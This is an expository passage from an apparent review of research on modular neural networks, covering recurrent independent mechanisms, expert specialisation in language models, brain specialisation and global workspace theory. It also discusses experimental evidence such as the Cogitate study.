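This bears on whether sparse variables belong to the world or to people's descriptions of it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats the "true" variables in such theorems as reference points rather than privileged things in the data. On this reading, a theorem establishes which distinctions a learner can draw, given its assumptions and the changes it sees. Two learners with the same observations but different assumptions could arrive at different variables, and people's concepts would be one possible set among several.

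Researchers usually test these methods on simulated data that meet the methods' own assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) instead tested them on a real device, a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several light sensors. The methods had to use the images and sensor readings to recover the five settings that control the device: the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. A simple network trained with the correct answers could recover all five from the images, so the images contained the necessary information.

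Gamella and colleagues tried three methods from different families, and none recovered the settings consistently. The first used 60,000 images, 10,000 under normal conditions and 10,000 for an intervention on each setting. Its recovered variables had an average correlation of 0.285 with the true ones, where 1 is perfect, and it produced very different causal graphs each time it ran. The correlation was 0.891 on images from a noise-free simulation of the tunnel. The method probably did worse on the real images because of noise from the flickering light and the sensors, which its theory does not allow for. The second method failed to separate the angles of the two filters, even though one of its inputs came from a sensor that measured one of the angles almost perfectly.

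The experiment gives serious reason to doubt the methods, since conditions for a camera in a street or kitchen are far messier. It does not test whether real high-level variables have sparse dependencies, because the researchers chose the causal links between the five settings.

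## Splitting knowledge into modules

If the mechanisms in the world mostly change one at a time, a learner could keep each mechanism in its own set of weights and update only that set when the mechanism changes. An ordinary recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each step of a sequence to the next, cannot easily do this, because each of its units can influence all the others. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) proposes a recurrent network that is divided into modules from the start. One of its examples is a pair of moving balls that follow their own paths and affect each other strongly only when they collide.

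An ordinary recurrent network that divides its units equally among *k* unrelated processes would have to set a fraction (*k* − 1)/*k* of its connections to exactly zero to keep the processes separate. With 600 units and six processes, that is 300,000 of 360,000 connections. Six separate modules of 100 units each start with only the other 60,000.

### How the modules compete

The network goes through four stages at each step. First, every module reads the input. The input at step *t* is a table *X* with one row for each element, such as a region of a video frame, plus a row of zeros called the null input. Module *k* turns its own state *h<sub>t,k</sub>* into a query and uses attention to read from the rows:

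$$A_{t,k}=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(h_{t,k}W^{q}_k)(XW^{e})^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)XW^{v}$$

*W<sup>e</sup>* and *W<sup>v</sup>* turn the rows into keys and values. *W<sup>q</sup><sub>k</sub>*, which only module *k* uses, turns that module's state into a query, so a module that has been tracking one ball can look for it in the next frame.

Second, the modules compete. Each module's attention weights add up to 1 across all the rows, so a module that puts little weight on the null input is attending to something relevant. The modules with the least weight on the null input win, up to a number the designer sets. For example, if four of six modules can win and their null weights are 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the modules with weights of 0.7 and 0.9 lose.

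Third, each winner updates its state with its own weights:

$$\tilde h_{t,k}=D_k(h_{t,k},A_{t,k})$$

*D<sub>k</sub>* is usually an LSTM, a standard recurrent unit with gates that control what it keeps and forgets. Modules that lose the competition do not update their state, so *h<sub>t+1,k</sub>* = *h<sub>t,k</sub>*.

Fourth, the winners exchange information by attention:

$$h_{t+1,k}=\tilde h_{t,k}+\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q_{t,k}K_t^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_t$$

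The query *q<sub>t,k</sub>* comes from the winning module's updated state, while *K<sub>t</sub>* and *V<sub>t</sub>* hold the keys and values of every module. Inactive modules can also supply information, since they may store something useful from earlier in the sequence. Later designs replace this direct exchange with a shared workspace.

### What the first modular networks achieved

Goyal and colleagues trained networks to take in ten random digits, followed by 50 blank inputs, and then reproduce the digits on a signal. All of the networks learned this task perfectly. The researchers then tested them with 200 blanks. The loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the right digits, was 0.00 for the modular network in each of four settings, 0.54 for a transformer, 3.56 for an LSTM with 600 units, and 4.32 for an LSTM with 300 units.

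Dividing the network into modules explains only part of this result. When the modules could not communicate, the network failed to learn even the training version in most settings. But a network with a single module, and therefore no division of knowledge, had a test loss of only 0.2. Unlike an LSTM, it could attend to its own state. Most of the advantage over LSTMs on this task therefore seems to come from attention.

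In a second test, the networks read images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time. They trained on images of 14 × 14 pixels and then had to classify larger ones, so the sequence grew from 196 steps to as many as 576. Random guessing would be correct about 10% of the time.

| Network | Accuracy at 16 × 16 | At 19 × 19 | At 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six modules, four active | 90.0% | 73.4% | 38.1% |
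| Six modules, five active | 88.3% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
| Six modules, all active | 85.5% | 56.2% | 30.9% |
| LSTM, 300 units | 86.8% | 42.3% | 25.2% |
| LSTM, 600 units | 84.5% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| Relational memory core | 89.6% | 54.2% | 27.8% |
| Transformer | 91.2% | 51.6% | 22.9% |

The relational memory core is a recurrent network whose memory slots exchange information freely at every step. The modular network with four active modules did far better on the larger images. But results did not get steadily worse as more modules became active, as they should have if competition caused the improvement. With five active modules, the network did no better than the baselines, yet with all six active, and so no competition, it beat every baseline at the largest size. Each figure is an average of three runs. Someone choosing the number of active modules without seeing the larger images could have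 picked any of the three settings.

A test with a simulated running animal gives better evidence for competition. The networks learned to imitate an expert controller, and then the researchers added noise to the animal's joints. The LSTM's reward fell from 5,400 to 2,500. The modular network's reward fell almost as far with all six modules active, from 5,500 to 2,700, but it fell only from 5,300 to 3,800 with three active.

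The modular network also predicted the paths of bouncing balls better than an LSTM when the number of balls changed from four in training to between six and eight at test, or the reverse. The LSTM still did worse with twice as many units. The modules did not each track a single ball, though. Early in training, their activity followed the balls' positions closely, but this match weakened as the predictions improved. Goyal and colleagues think this was because predictable motion needs less constant attention.

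The researchers replaced the LSTM in an Atari-playing reinforcement learning agent with six modules and changed nothing else. The agent's average score rose from 3,090 to 21,040 in Asterix and from 1,612 to 2,152 in Alien, and it also did better across the suite as a whole. A version without competition for the input did substantially worse than the full network but still beat the LSTM, so much of the gain again came from other parts of the design.

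### Collapse and specialisation

These experiments show that a modular network can generalise better, but not that it does so because each module has learned a separate mechanism. To test that, researchers need to know the true mechanisms. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, therefore generated data from rules they had written themselves. In the simplest version, an example consists of two random numbers and a label *c* that picks one of *R* rules:

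$$y=\alpha_c x_1+\beta_c x_2$$

Each rule had its own *α* and *β*, and the network had to predict *y* from the two numbers and the label. Other versions used sequences, with rules suited to attention or to recurrent networks. The modular networks had as many modules as rules, and their output was a weighted sum of the modules' outputs, ŷ = Σ *p<sub>m</sub>* ŷ<sub>*m*</sub>, where *p<sub>m</sub>* is module *m*'s share of the weight.

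| Model | How the network sets each module's share |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | It has no modules, only one large network |
| Modular | Each module computes its share from the numbers and the label |
| Modular-op | A separate function computes the shares from the label alone |
| GT-Modular | The label switches on exactly one module, a different one for each rule |

The last model is perfectly specialised because the researchers gave it the correct assignment. Given enough capacity, each of the other models could compute everything that the more specialised ones can. So if a modular network does worse than the perfectly specialised one, training has failed to find a better solution that the network could have computed.

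Mittal and colleagues measured two ways in which a modular network can go wrong. One is collapse, in which some modules do little or nothing. Their measure for the least-used module, when all rules are equally common, is

$$C_W=1-R\,\min_m p(m)$$

where *p*(*m*) is the module's average share. This is 0 if all modules do equal work and 1 if one of them is never active. The other problem is poor specialisation. One measure of it compares modules and rules through their mutual information *I*, which is how much knowing the active module reveals about the rule:

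$$S=1-\frac{I(\text{module};\text{rule})}{\log R}$$

Suppose a network has four modules and four rules. Modules 1 and 2 handle one rule each, module 4 handles the other two, and module 3 is never active. Then *C<sub>W</sub>* is 1. The mutual information is 1.5 bits out of a possible 2, so *S* is 0.25. If every module instead contributes a quarter to every rule, *C<sub>W</sub>* falls to 0 but *S* rises to 1. A network can therefore use all its modules without any of them specialising.

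The researchers trained about 20,000 networks on between 2 and 32 rules. Perfect specialisation usually gave the best results, on familiar data and on shifted data, such as longer sequences. Its advantage grew with the number of rules. With only a few rules, monolithic networks often did as well or better. Modular networks that had to learn their own division of labour beat monolithic ones by only a small margin. These modular networks suffered from collapse and poor specialisation, which worsened as rules were added. Giving the network the right information for choosing modules, as in Modular-op, helped only somewhat.

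This is probably because, given the formula for the output, gradient descent changes a module in proportion to its share. A module that starts with a small share therefore learns slowly and stays less useful than the others. Small weights cause the plateaus in linear networks in much the same way.

The study may understate the value of modules. Its networks received unlimited fresh training data, whereas a built-in bias should help most when data are scarce. The researchers also did not tune the training settings for each network. The study still weakens the design claim for modularity. Engineers know how to give a network separate parts, but not how to make each part learn a separate mechanism.

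### When a built-in division helps

Parts of a network are more likely to specialise when little information can pass between them. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, connected two groups of 100 units and gave each group its own handwritten digit. The network had to identify one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. The groups therefore needed to exchange only whether each digit was odd or even.

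The 100 units in one group could have up to 10,000 connections to the other. On two of the three measures of specialisation, the groups began to specialise only when fewer than about 100 connections remained. A standard measure of how modular a wiring diagram is, whose maximum is 0.5 for two equal groups, was already 0.35 in networks with little or no specialisation. So a map of the brain's wiring could show clear clusters that are not specialised.

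Modules seem to help most when a task requires new combinations of familiar parts. Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026), in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, used questions such as whether one object is to the left of another, with 36 objects and four spatial relations. They controlled how many different right-hand objects appeared with each left-hand object in training, then tested the network on pairs absent from training. Their network divides a picture among modules with separate weights. Each module also has a direction, called its phase, and receives messages mainly from modules with similar phases.

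With one partner per object, this network answered 72.9% of the questions about new pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 81.1% with two partners and 96.3% with four. In these three cases, it beat the next best of the other networks, which included a transformer, by 3.9 to 5.9 percentage points. The advantage disappeared with eight or more partners. On a different test, which asked about relations among several objects but not about new combinations, the modular network scored 91.9% and a transformer 93.7%.

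Further tests suggest that the advantage comes from the division into modules. When all the modules shared one set of recurrent weights, accuracy with one partner fell from 72.9% to 67.0%, though the network also had fewer parameters. A version that matched modules by content instead of phase did about as well as the original. When Willems and colleagues swapped the picture regions that the trained modules held, accuracy fell to chance, so the modules were not interchangeable. Nobody tested whether a module's skill would transfer to another task.

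In 2024 Simon Schug and colleagues identified some conditions under which a network can generalise to new combinations of modules. They analysed networks that learn from examples produced by another, modular network, and proved that the learner can recover the hidden modules, up to a simple transformation, without seeing every combination. It must see every module, however, and the combinations it sees must link the modules together. If modules A and B only ever appear together, and so do C and D, the examples do not determine what A and C would do as a pair.

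Even when a modular solution exists, gradient descent may not reach it. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, found that networks learned reusable parts only when they had the right depth for the target function and the right pattern of missing connections. Having few connections was not enough. They explain this partly by how much of the space of possible weights each kind of solution occupies, the same quantity that gives untrained networks their simplicity bias.

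In continual learning, where tasks arrive one after another, the benefit of modules depends on how a network represents its tasks. Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, using Holton and colleagues' task with seasonal plants. They compared a recurrent network that had a single group of 50 units with one that had two groups of 25, one for each task, and a shared output layer. They multiplied the starting weights by factors from 0.001 to 2 to move the networks between the rich and lazy regimes. They measured dimensionality as the number of independent directions that account for 99% of the variation in the hidden units' activity.

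In the lazy regime, dimensionality was high and the two networks behaved alike. In the rich regime, the tasks had few directions to share. Learning the second task then damaged the single-group network's knowledge of the first, while the modular network, which had two groups, kept it. The modular network also arranged the tasks by similarity, with closely aligned representations for identical rules and more separate ones for very different rules.

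This result concerns only one benefit of modules, protection from forgetting. The modular network forgot little at any weight scale, so modules mattered in the rich regime because the single network forgot there. The researchers also sent each task to its own group by hand, so the network did not have to solve the problem that Mittal and colleagues' modules failed to solve. Changing the starting weights affects both dimensionality and how training proceeds, so dimensionality may not be the cause. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (Korte, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern, but it comes from the same research group and uses the same protocol.

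### Experts in language models

Many large language models use a form of modularity called mixture of experts. Some layers of these transformers contain many small networks, known as experts, instead of one network. For each piece of text, a router scores the experts and activates only a few, and the layer adds their outputs, weighted by the router. Mittal and colleagues studied the same weighted sum, and the selection of experts resembles the competition in recurrent independent mechanisms.

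The differences are large, however. Experts allow a model to have more parameters without using all of them on each piece of text, and designers do not usually intend each expert to correspond to one mechanism in the world. Experts keep no state of their own from one step to the next and do not query each other. They add their results to a common stream, which the attention operations in the next layer can read. Some models spread the work evenly among experts to prevent collapse, but equal use does not produce specialisation. Four modules that each contribute a quarter to every rule, for example, are used equally but do not specialise.

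Researchers disagree about whether experts specialise in subjects or only respond to particular words. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, examined individual units, or neurons, inside the experts of six models. For each kind of text, such as mathematics, medicine or code, they selected the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most to the output. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of these neurons. Samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%, which is still more than the roughly 6% expected from random selection.

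The specialised neurons were concentrated in some experts but made up only part of each one. Experts in which a subject's neurons were over-represented made up 13% to 23% of all experts and contained 66% to 83% of the neurons important only for that subject. The router also sent them more text on that subject. Most experts still served several subjects, which may explain why earlier studies of routing disagreed. In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), 56.2% of the experts in one model preferentially processed either Hebrew or English text, compared with about a quarter in another model.

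The divisions also follow features that have little to do with mechanisms, such as question format. Zhou and colleagues found that multiple-choice questions and free-form answers on the same subject shared only about 35% of their important neurons, while two samples in the same format shared more than 60%. Expert modules therefore provide some evidence that competing parts specialise, but little evidence that those parts come to match the causal structure of the world.

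### Specialised regions and flexible cortex

Human brains have regions that respond selectively to faces, places, speech and music. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that higher-level thought also divides into separate systems. One network supports language, another supports reasoning about other people's minds, and a third supports reasoning about physical objects. Nearly every healthy adult has the same broad arrangement. Mathematics and logic rely on a fourth, called the multiple demand network, which is active during many kinds of difficult tasks.

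Evolutionary psychologists such as Cosmides and Tooby would expect specialised circuits, but a single learning procedure could also produce them if different regions receive different inputs. Specialisation therefore does not show that evolution built each circuit.

Experiments on ferrets support this second explanation. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the brain's relay station for sound, so that the auditory cortex received visual signals. Many of its cells came to respond to lines at particular angles, and cells with similar preferences grouped together, as they do in the visual cortex, though in a less orderly way. In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur reported that the animals could use these signals. When a light appeared where only the rewired pathway could detect it, the ferrets gave the response they had learned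 for lights, not the one for sounds. They could also tell striped patterns apart, but their vision through this pathway was less sharp than normal.

The ferret experiments show that a region's input largely determines what it does. But the less orderly map and the blurred vision suggest that the auditory cortex is not a perfect substitute for the visual cortex. Vision and hearing are also both senses, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether the regions for language or for understanding other minds could exchange roles.

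Evidence from humans is consistent with general-purpose brain tissue becoming specialised through experience. When people learn to read, part of their left visual cortex comes to respond selectively to written words, and writing is too recent for a dedicated circuit to have evolved. Some people process language mainly in the right hemisphere with no apparent impairment. Children who lose a whole hemisphere to epilepsy surgery can develop close to normal abilities with the other one. Yet specialised regions appear in much the same places in most people, so something inherited must guide the process, perhaps by determining which signals reach which part of the cortex.

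### Modules that nobody designed

If one learning procedure can create specialised regions in a brain, it might also create modules in a network whose designers did not build them in. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for modules in ordinary trained networks in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* They froze a network's weights and trained a mask to switch off those that a chosen function did not need. They then tested whether the network used separate weights for different functions, and whether it used the same weights when it needed the same function twice.

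The networks broadly used different weights for different operations. One that learned both to add and to multiply two-digit numbers used partly separate weights in its hidden layers for the two. But the networks did not reuse the same weights when they needed the same operation twice. A standard network and an LSTM each received two pairs of numbers, had to add up each pair, and learned addition separately for each. When the researchers removed the weights needed for the first sum, accuracy on that sum fell to 20% in the standard network and 2% in the LSTM, while accuracy on the second sum was still 94% and 100%, respectively.

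This matters for systematic generalisation, because a learner that stores a rule separately for each situation has no rule to apply in a new one. Csordás and colleagues found the same problem in a toy language of commands like "jump twice". They trained an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of commands, then looked for the weights each network needed when "jump" was not combined with other words. With only those weights, the networks could not handle the combinations, even though the rules were the same, so they had stored some combinations separately.

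Csordás and colleagues suspect that the difficulty is moving information to the right place. To use one adder for two sums, a network has to bring different numbers to the same weights and send the results to different outputs. In an ordinary network, the weights that move information also change it. Attention can move information with less change, which is a reason to expect more reuse in large transformers than in the small networks of 2020.

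Training on a task with separate parts may not be enough to produce modules. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that networks often solve such tasks without modules, but develop them under a training penalty modelled on noise that grows with a unit's activity, as it does in real neurons. A plausible reason is that a unit shared by two functions passes its noise to both.

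How modular a network looks also depends on the coordinates used to describe its activity. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) argues that a network may keep two functions separate even when every neuron contributes to both. For example, if one function uses the sum of two neurons' activity and the other uses their difference, neither neuron is specialised, but a change of coordinates separates the functions completely. Searching for coordinates that separate functions might produce modules in any network, so the paper includes a control with randomly shuffled labels, in which no modules appeared. Some pairs of tasks remained mixed even under the best change of coordinates.

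Han and colleagues make the most direct comparison between networks and people. They tested six language models, with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron, the researchers estimated how much the answer would change if they replaced its activity on one problem with its activity on the other. They selected the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task.

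Tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. When the researchers grouped the tasks by their shared neurons alone, the groups closely matched the four domains. Replacing the activity of one task's neurons reduced accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by 25.9 percentage points, and on tasks in other domains by 2.5. In GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks, the method separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. The GPT-2 result makes it less likely that the domains differ only in vocabulary.

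The modules in these models overlap. Even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than randomly chosen sets of the same size, which would have about 0.1% or less in common. Within a domain, most of the important neurons still differ from task to task. The sharing within a domain, for example between arithmetic problems in different formats, is closer to the reuse that Csordás and colleagues failed to find. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) also presents evidence that language models use shared mechanisms to work out what others believe and what a speaker means, two abilities that also overlap in human brains.

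Han and colleagues compare their finding to the separate evolution of wings in bats and birds, which suggests that wings suit the problem of flight. They also argue that the finding weakens the idea that brain regions specialise to save energy. Brains use about a fifth of the body's energy, and keeping most neurons quiet during any one task saves some of it. Language models have no such reason to keep neurons quiet, yet they also specialise.

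The resemblance between human and network modules could come from the tasks rather than from a shared inductive bias, since grammar and falling objects may require different computations. A learner that adds two separate pairs of numbers has more choice because it could use the same part for both sums, but the small networks that Csordás and colleagues studied did not.

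## Passing information through a narrow shared workspace

Specialised modules still have to combine their information. In recurrent independent mechanisms, each active module can query every other module directly. Global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness, proposes that the brain's specialised processes instead share one store that holds very little at a time. According to *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* (Baars, Geld and Kozma, 2021), it began in the 1980s as a purely psychological theory. Bernard Baars proposed that version, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed how neurons could implement it.

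According to the theory, processes such as recognising faces and understanding speech run in parallel and mostly outside awareness. They compete to put their results into the workspace. The workspace then broadcasts the winning content to all the other processes, so the person can talk about it, remember it or act on it. *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* describes conscious experience under this theory as sequential, with only a few items present at any moment.

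In Dehaene and Changeux's version, the workspace is a network of neurons with long fibres that link the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to other regions. These neurons excite one another in loops. A weak signal fades before the loops amplify it, but a slightly stronger one sets off a sudden burst of activity across the whole network, called ignition. In a simulation from their 2005 paper, *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, disabling the connections from higher areas back to lower ones prevented ignition, and activity lasted only in proportion to the stimulus.

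The few-principles hypothesis depends only on the functional part of this theory, that many processes share a limited channel, and not on the claim that access to the channel makes something conscious.

### A threshold for seeing

If ignition is all-or-none, a gradual change in a stimulus should produce a sudden change in what people see. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, flashed a digit for 16 milliseconds and then surrounded its location with letters, which can keep people from seeing the digit. The letters appeared between 16 and 100 milliseconds after the digit. Participants judged whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5 and rated its visibility on a continuous scale.

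The ratings formed two clusters, "not seen" and "maximal visibility", with few in between. The share of digits that people saw rose steeply between delays of 33 and 66 milliseconds. Scalp recordings showed considerable processing of unseen digits in the first 250 milliseconds. After 270 milliseconds, activity that followed the same steep curve as the reports spread across frontal, parietal and temporal regions. At delays of 50 and 66 milliseconds, people compared digits with the number 5 better than chance even when they said they had not seen them, so some specialised processing does not need the workspace.

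The attentional blink shows a similar pattern. When two targets appear in quick succession, people often miss the second. Dehaene (2026) describes recordings by Claire Sergent and colleagues in which late brain waves were either present or absent, matching people's all-or-none visibility ratings.

Evidence from brain damage makes it less likely that late frontal activity comes from reporting a stimulus rather than from seeing it. In the lecture *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, Dehaene (2026) reviews a study of 15 patients with damage to the left prefrontal cortex. To see a digit, the patients needed a longer delay between it and the letters that followed it. They also reported seeing less than healthy people did, even when the two groups were equally accurate.

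### The Cogitate experiment

The Cogitate consortium tested global neuronal workspace theory and a rival, integrated information theory, using images that were always easy to see (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, *Nature*). Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself and places it mainly at the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on predictions and criteria for failure, and neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

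The 256 participants saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and looked out for two target images, such as one face and one object. When the targets were a face and an object, letters were irrelevant to the task, which helped separate the brain's response to seeing them from its response to the task. The researchers used brain scans in 120 people, magnetic recordings in 102, and electrodes inside the brains of 34 epilepsy patients.

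| Prediction of global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|
| Prefrontal activity carries the content of what people see, even when it is irrelevant to the task | It carried the image's category but not its identity, and its orientation weakly at best |
| Prefrontal cortex ignites when an image appears and again when it disappears | There was a burst when the image appeared but generally none when it disappeared |
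| Prefrontal and visual areas briefly synchronise | The measure chosen in advance did not support this, but a second measure did |

A program could tell faces from objects with about 70% accuracy using electrode signals from prefrontal cortex and more than 95% using signals from areas at the back of the brain, where guessing would give 50%. The prefrontal signal lasted 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, however long the image stayed on the screen. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when an image appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses. The same analysis could detect that pair, since it found it in ten electrodes in visual areas. A looser search found one prefrontal electrode with two responses, both earlier than predicted.

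The rival theory also failed a central test, because areas at the back of the cortex did not stay synchronised while the image was visible. Ferrante and colleagues consider the lack of a response when the image disappeared the most serious problem for workspace theory. The change to a blank screen is a clear change in experience, so the workspace should have responded to it.

They also ask whether the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything people are conscious of or only abstract content such as categories. The second possibility would require revising the theory, but it would fit well with Bengio's consciousness prior, in which a small conscious state holds a few high-level variables and not the details of an image.

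### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the theory emphasise the predictions that succeeded. *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace* points out that the burst after an image appeared had the predicted timing and did not depend on the image's duration or relevance. The paper also objects that the experiment used only visible images, so it could not test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing.

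Dehaene explains the missing response by suggesting that participants may have noticed each image briefly and then turned to other thoughts, so its disappearance never entered the workspace. He also says that a response at disappearance was not a core prediction. The criteria agreed in advance weaken this defence, because under them the absence of the two bursts would be a problem for the theory.

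Dehaene's explanation, however, predicts that if an image occupies the workspace only briefly, it should delay a second task when it appears but not when it disappears. *Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period* reports two experiments in which people responded to sounds that came at either moment. The appearance of an image reliably slowed their responses, even when the image was irrelevant. Its disappearance had a much weaker and less consistent effect.

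This supports the idea that images occupy a narrow channel only briefly. It is less certain that the channel is conscious access. Marti, Sigman and Dehaene summarise earlier work as showing that people process sensations in parallel, but that "conscious access and/or response selection" happens strictly one item at a time. A queue for choosing responses could cause the delay without involving consciousness. Either process would be a shared bottleneck, which is what matters for the comparison with machines.

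### Why a narrow channel might help a learner

Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* that a bottleneck like the human one has advantages for any learner made of modules. If so, the human bottleneck may be more than a limitation of the brain, and engineers would have a reason to copy it.

One advantage of a shared workspace is that modules must use a common code. In the paper's example of driving a car, one module might detect danger from sounds and another from images, and the warning might have to interrupt either steering or tuning the radio. Ten modules that communicate in pairs have 90 one-way links, and each link could develop its own code. If all messages pass through one channel, every module has to write and read in a compatible form. A module that detects danger from sounds can then replace one that detects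 it from images, and the steering module can respond to a warning from a module that has never sent it a message before.

The limit on writing to the workspace also keeps out unimportant information. Goyal and colleagues connect this limit to an assumption about how high-level variables depend on one another, much as Bengio does for the small conscious state.

A second account holds that a shared code causes the limit, rather than the reverse. Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen trace people's difficulty in doing several things at once to a trade-off in learning. A network learns a new task faster if it reuses representations from old tasks, but tasks that use the same representation interfere when performed together. For example, someone who sees the word "green" in red ink cannot say the word and the colour at the same time, because both tasks need the same speech system. Separate representations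 would remove the interference, but the network would have to learn each task from scratch.

Steven Frankland, Taylor Webb and Cohen apply similar reasoning to limits on how many things people can perceive or remember at once. A network that represents objects with ten possible colours and ten possible shapes needs 100 units if it has one for every combination, and what it learns about red squares doesn't apply to red circles. If it instead has one unit for each colour and one for each shape, it needs only 20, and what it learns about red applies to every shape.

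But if the network processes a red square and a blue circle together, the four active units fit a blue square and a red circle equally well. Three objects with different colours and shapes allow six pairings, and four allow 24. The network can avoid the confusion by processing one object at a time. On this account, the same code that generalises well also limits how many objects the network can process at once.

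If the bottleneck creates the shared code, engineers should benefit from building a bottleneck into their networks. If the shared code instead creates the bottleneck, networks that generalise well should run into similar limits without anyone adding them.

### Capacity limits in vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are useful for testing the second account because their designers did not intend them to have human-like limits. In 2024 Declan Campbell, Webb, Cohen and colleagues examined why such models could describe complicated photographs but failed at simple tasks such as counting. The models were good at finding an object that differed from the rest in one feature. When the target differed only in its combination of features, like a red square among red circles and blue squares, they became less accurate as the number of objects grew.

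People show a similar weakness when a picture appears too briefly for them to attend to its objects one by one. Campbell and colleagues concluded that both weaknesses come from using one set of representations for several objects at once. In 2025 Nicholas Budny and colleagues found that vision-language models were least accurate on the visual problems that took people longest, which suggests that people solved these problems in steps that the models did not carry out.

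This is better evidence for a shared principle than success on the same task would be, because the theory predicts particular errors. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones that Campbell and colleagues tested, so the results do not show that current models still fail. A model that learned to examine objects one at a time would do better and still be consistent with the theory.

A workspace also has to select the right content. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, read concepts from the internal states of vision-language models. Whether a question asked about an object or its colour, for instance, affected which concepts were easiest to read. During training, the models learned to represent the concepts before they learned to select them reliably. These results do not measure how many items a model can handle.

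### A network with a shared workspace

Goyal and colleagues built a workspace into several kinds of network. It consists of a few slots, each a list of numbers, which form the rows of a table *M*. The modules' current states form the rows of another table, *R*. In a transformer, each position in the input counts as a module. At every step, each slot uses attention to collect information from the modules:

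$$M\leftarrow\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(MW^{q})(RW^{e})^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)RW^{v}$$

*W<sup>q</sup>*, *W<sup>e</sup>* and *W<sup>v</sup>* are trained weights that produce the queries, keys and values. The queries come from the slots, so what the workspace already holds influences what enters it next. A slot's attention weights sum to 1 across the modules, so a larger share for one module leaves less for the others. In a stricter version, only the few modules with the highest scores can write to the workspace. Gates then combine the new content with the old, which lets the workspace keep information from one step to the next.

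All modules then read from the workspace, including those that could not write. Module *k*, with state *h<sub>k</sub>*, gives slot *j*, with content *m<sub>j</sub>*, the attention weight *s<sub>k,j</sub>*:

$$s_{k,j}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(h_kU^{q})(m_jU^{e})^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right),\qquad h_k\leftarrow h_k+\sum_j s_{k,j}\,m_jU^{v}$$

Here *U<sup>q</sup>*, *U<sup>e</sup>* and *U<sup>v</sup>* are a second set of trained weights. Each module adds what it reads to its own state and then processes the result separately.

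The workspace also reduces computation. If *n* modules attend to one another directly, the network computes *n*<sup>2</sup> matching scores. With a workspace of *m* slots, it computes about *nm* scores for writing and *nm* for reading. In one task, the network processed an image as 256 patches and had eight slots, so the number of scores fell from 65,536 to 4,096. Doubling the number of patches would quadruple the number of scores with direct attention but only double it with the workspace.

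### How much the workspace helped

The clearest results came from predicting the motion of bouncing balls. Goyal and colleagues took a modular network whose modules communicated directly and gave it workspaces of different sizes. They measured its prediction errors and how well its internal representation kept the balls apart, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Communication between modules | Separation of the balls | Prediction error |
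|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| Workspace with 2 slots | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| Workspace with 4 slots | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| Workspace with 5 slots | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| Workspace with 8 slots | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| Workspace with 10 slots | 0.351 | 0.080 |

Goyal and colleagues take the decline at ten slots as support for limited capacity. But an intermediate size worked best, and the network did worse with two slots than with no workspace. A gradually loosening bottleneck also does not easily explain why performance changed so little between five and eight slots and so much between eight and ten.

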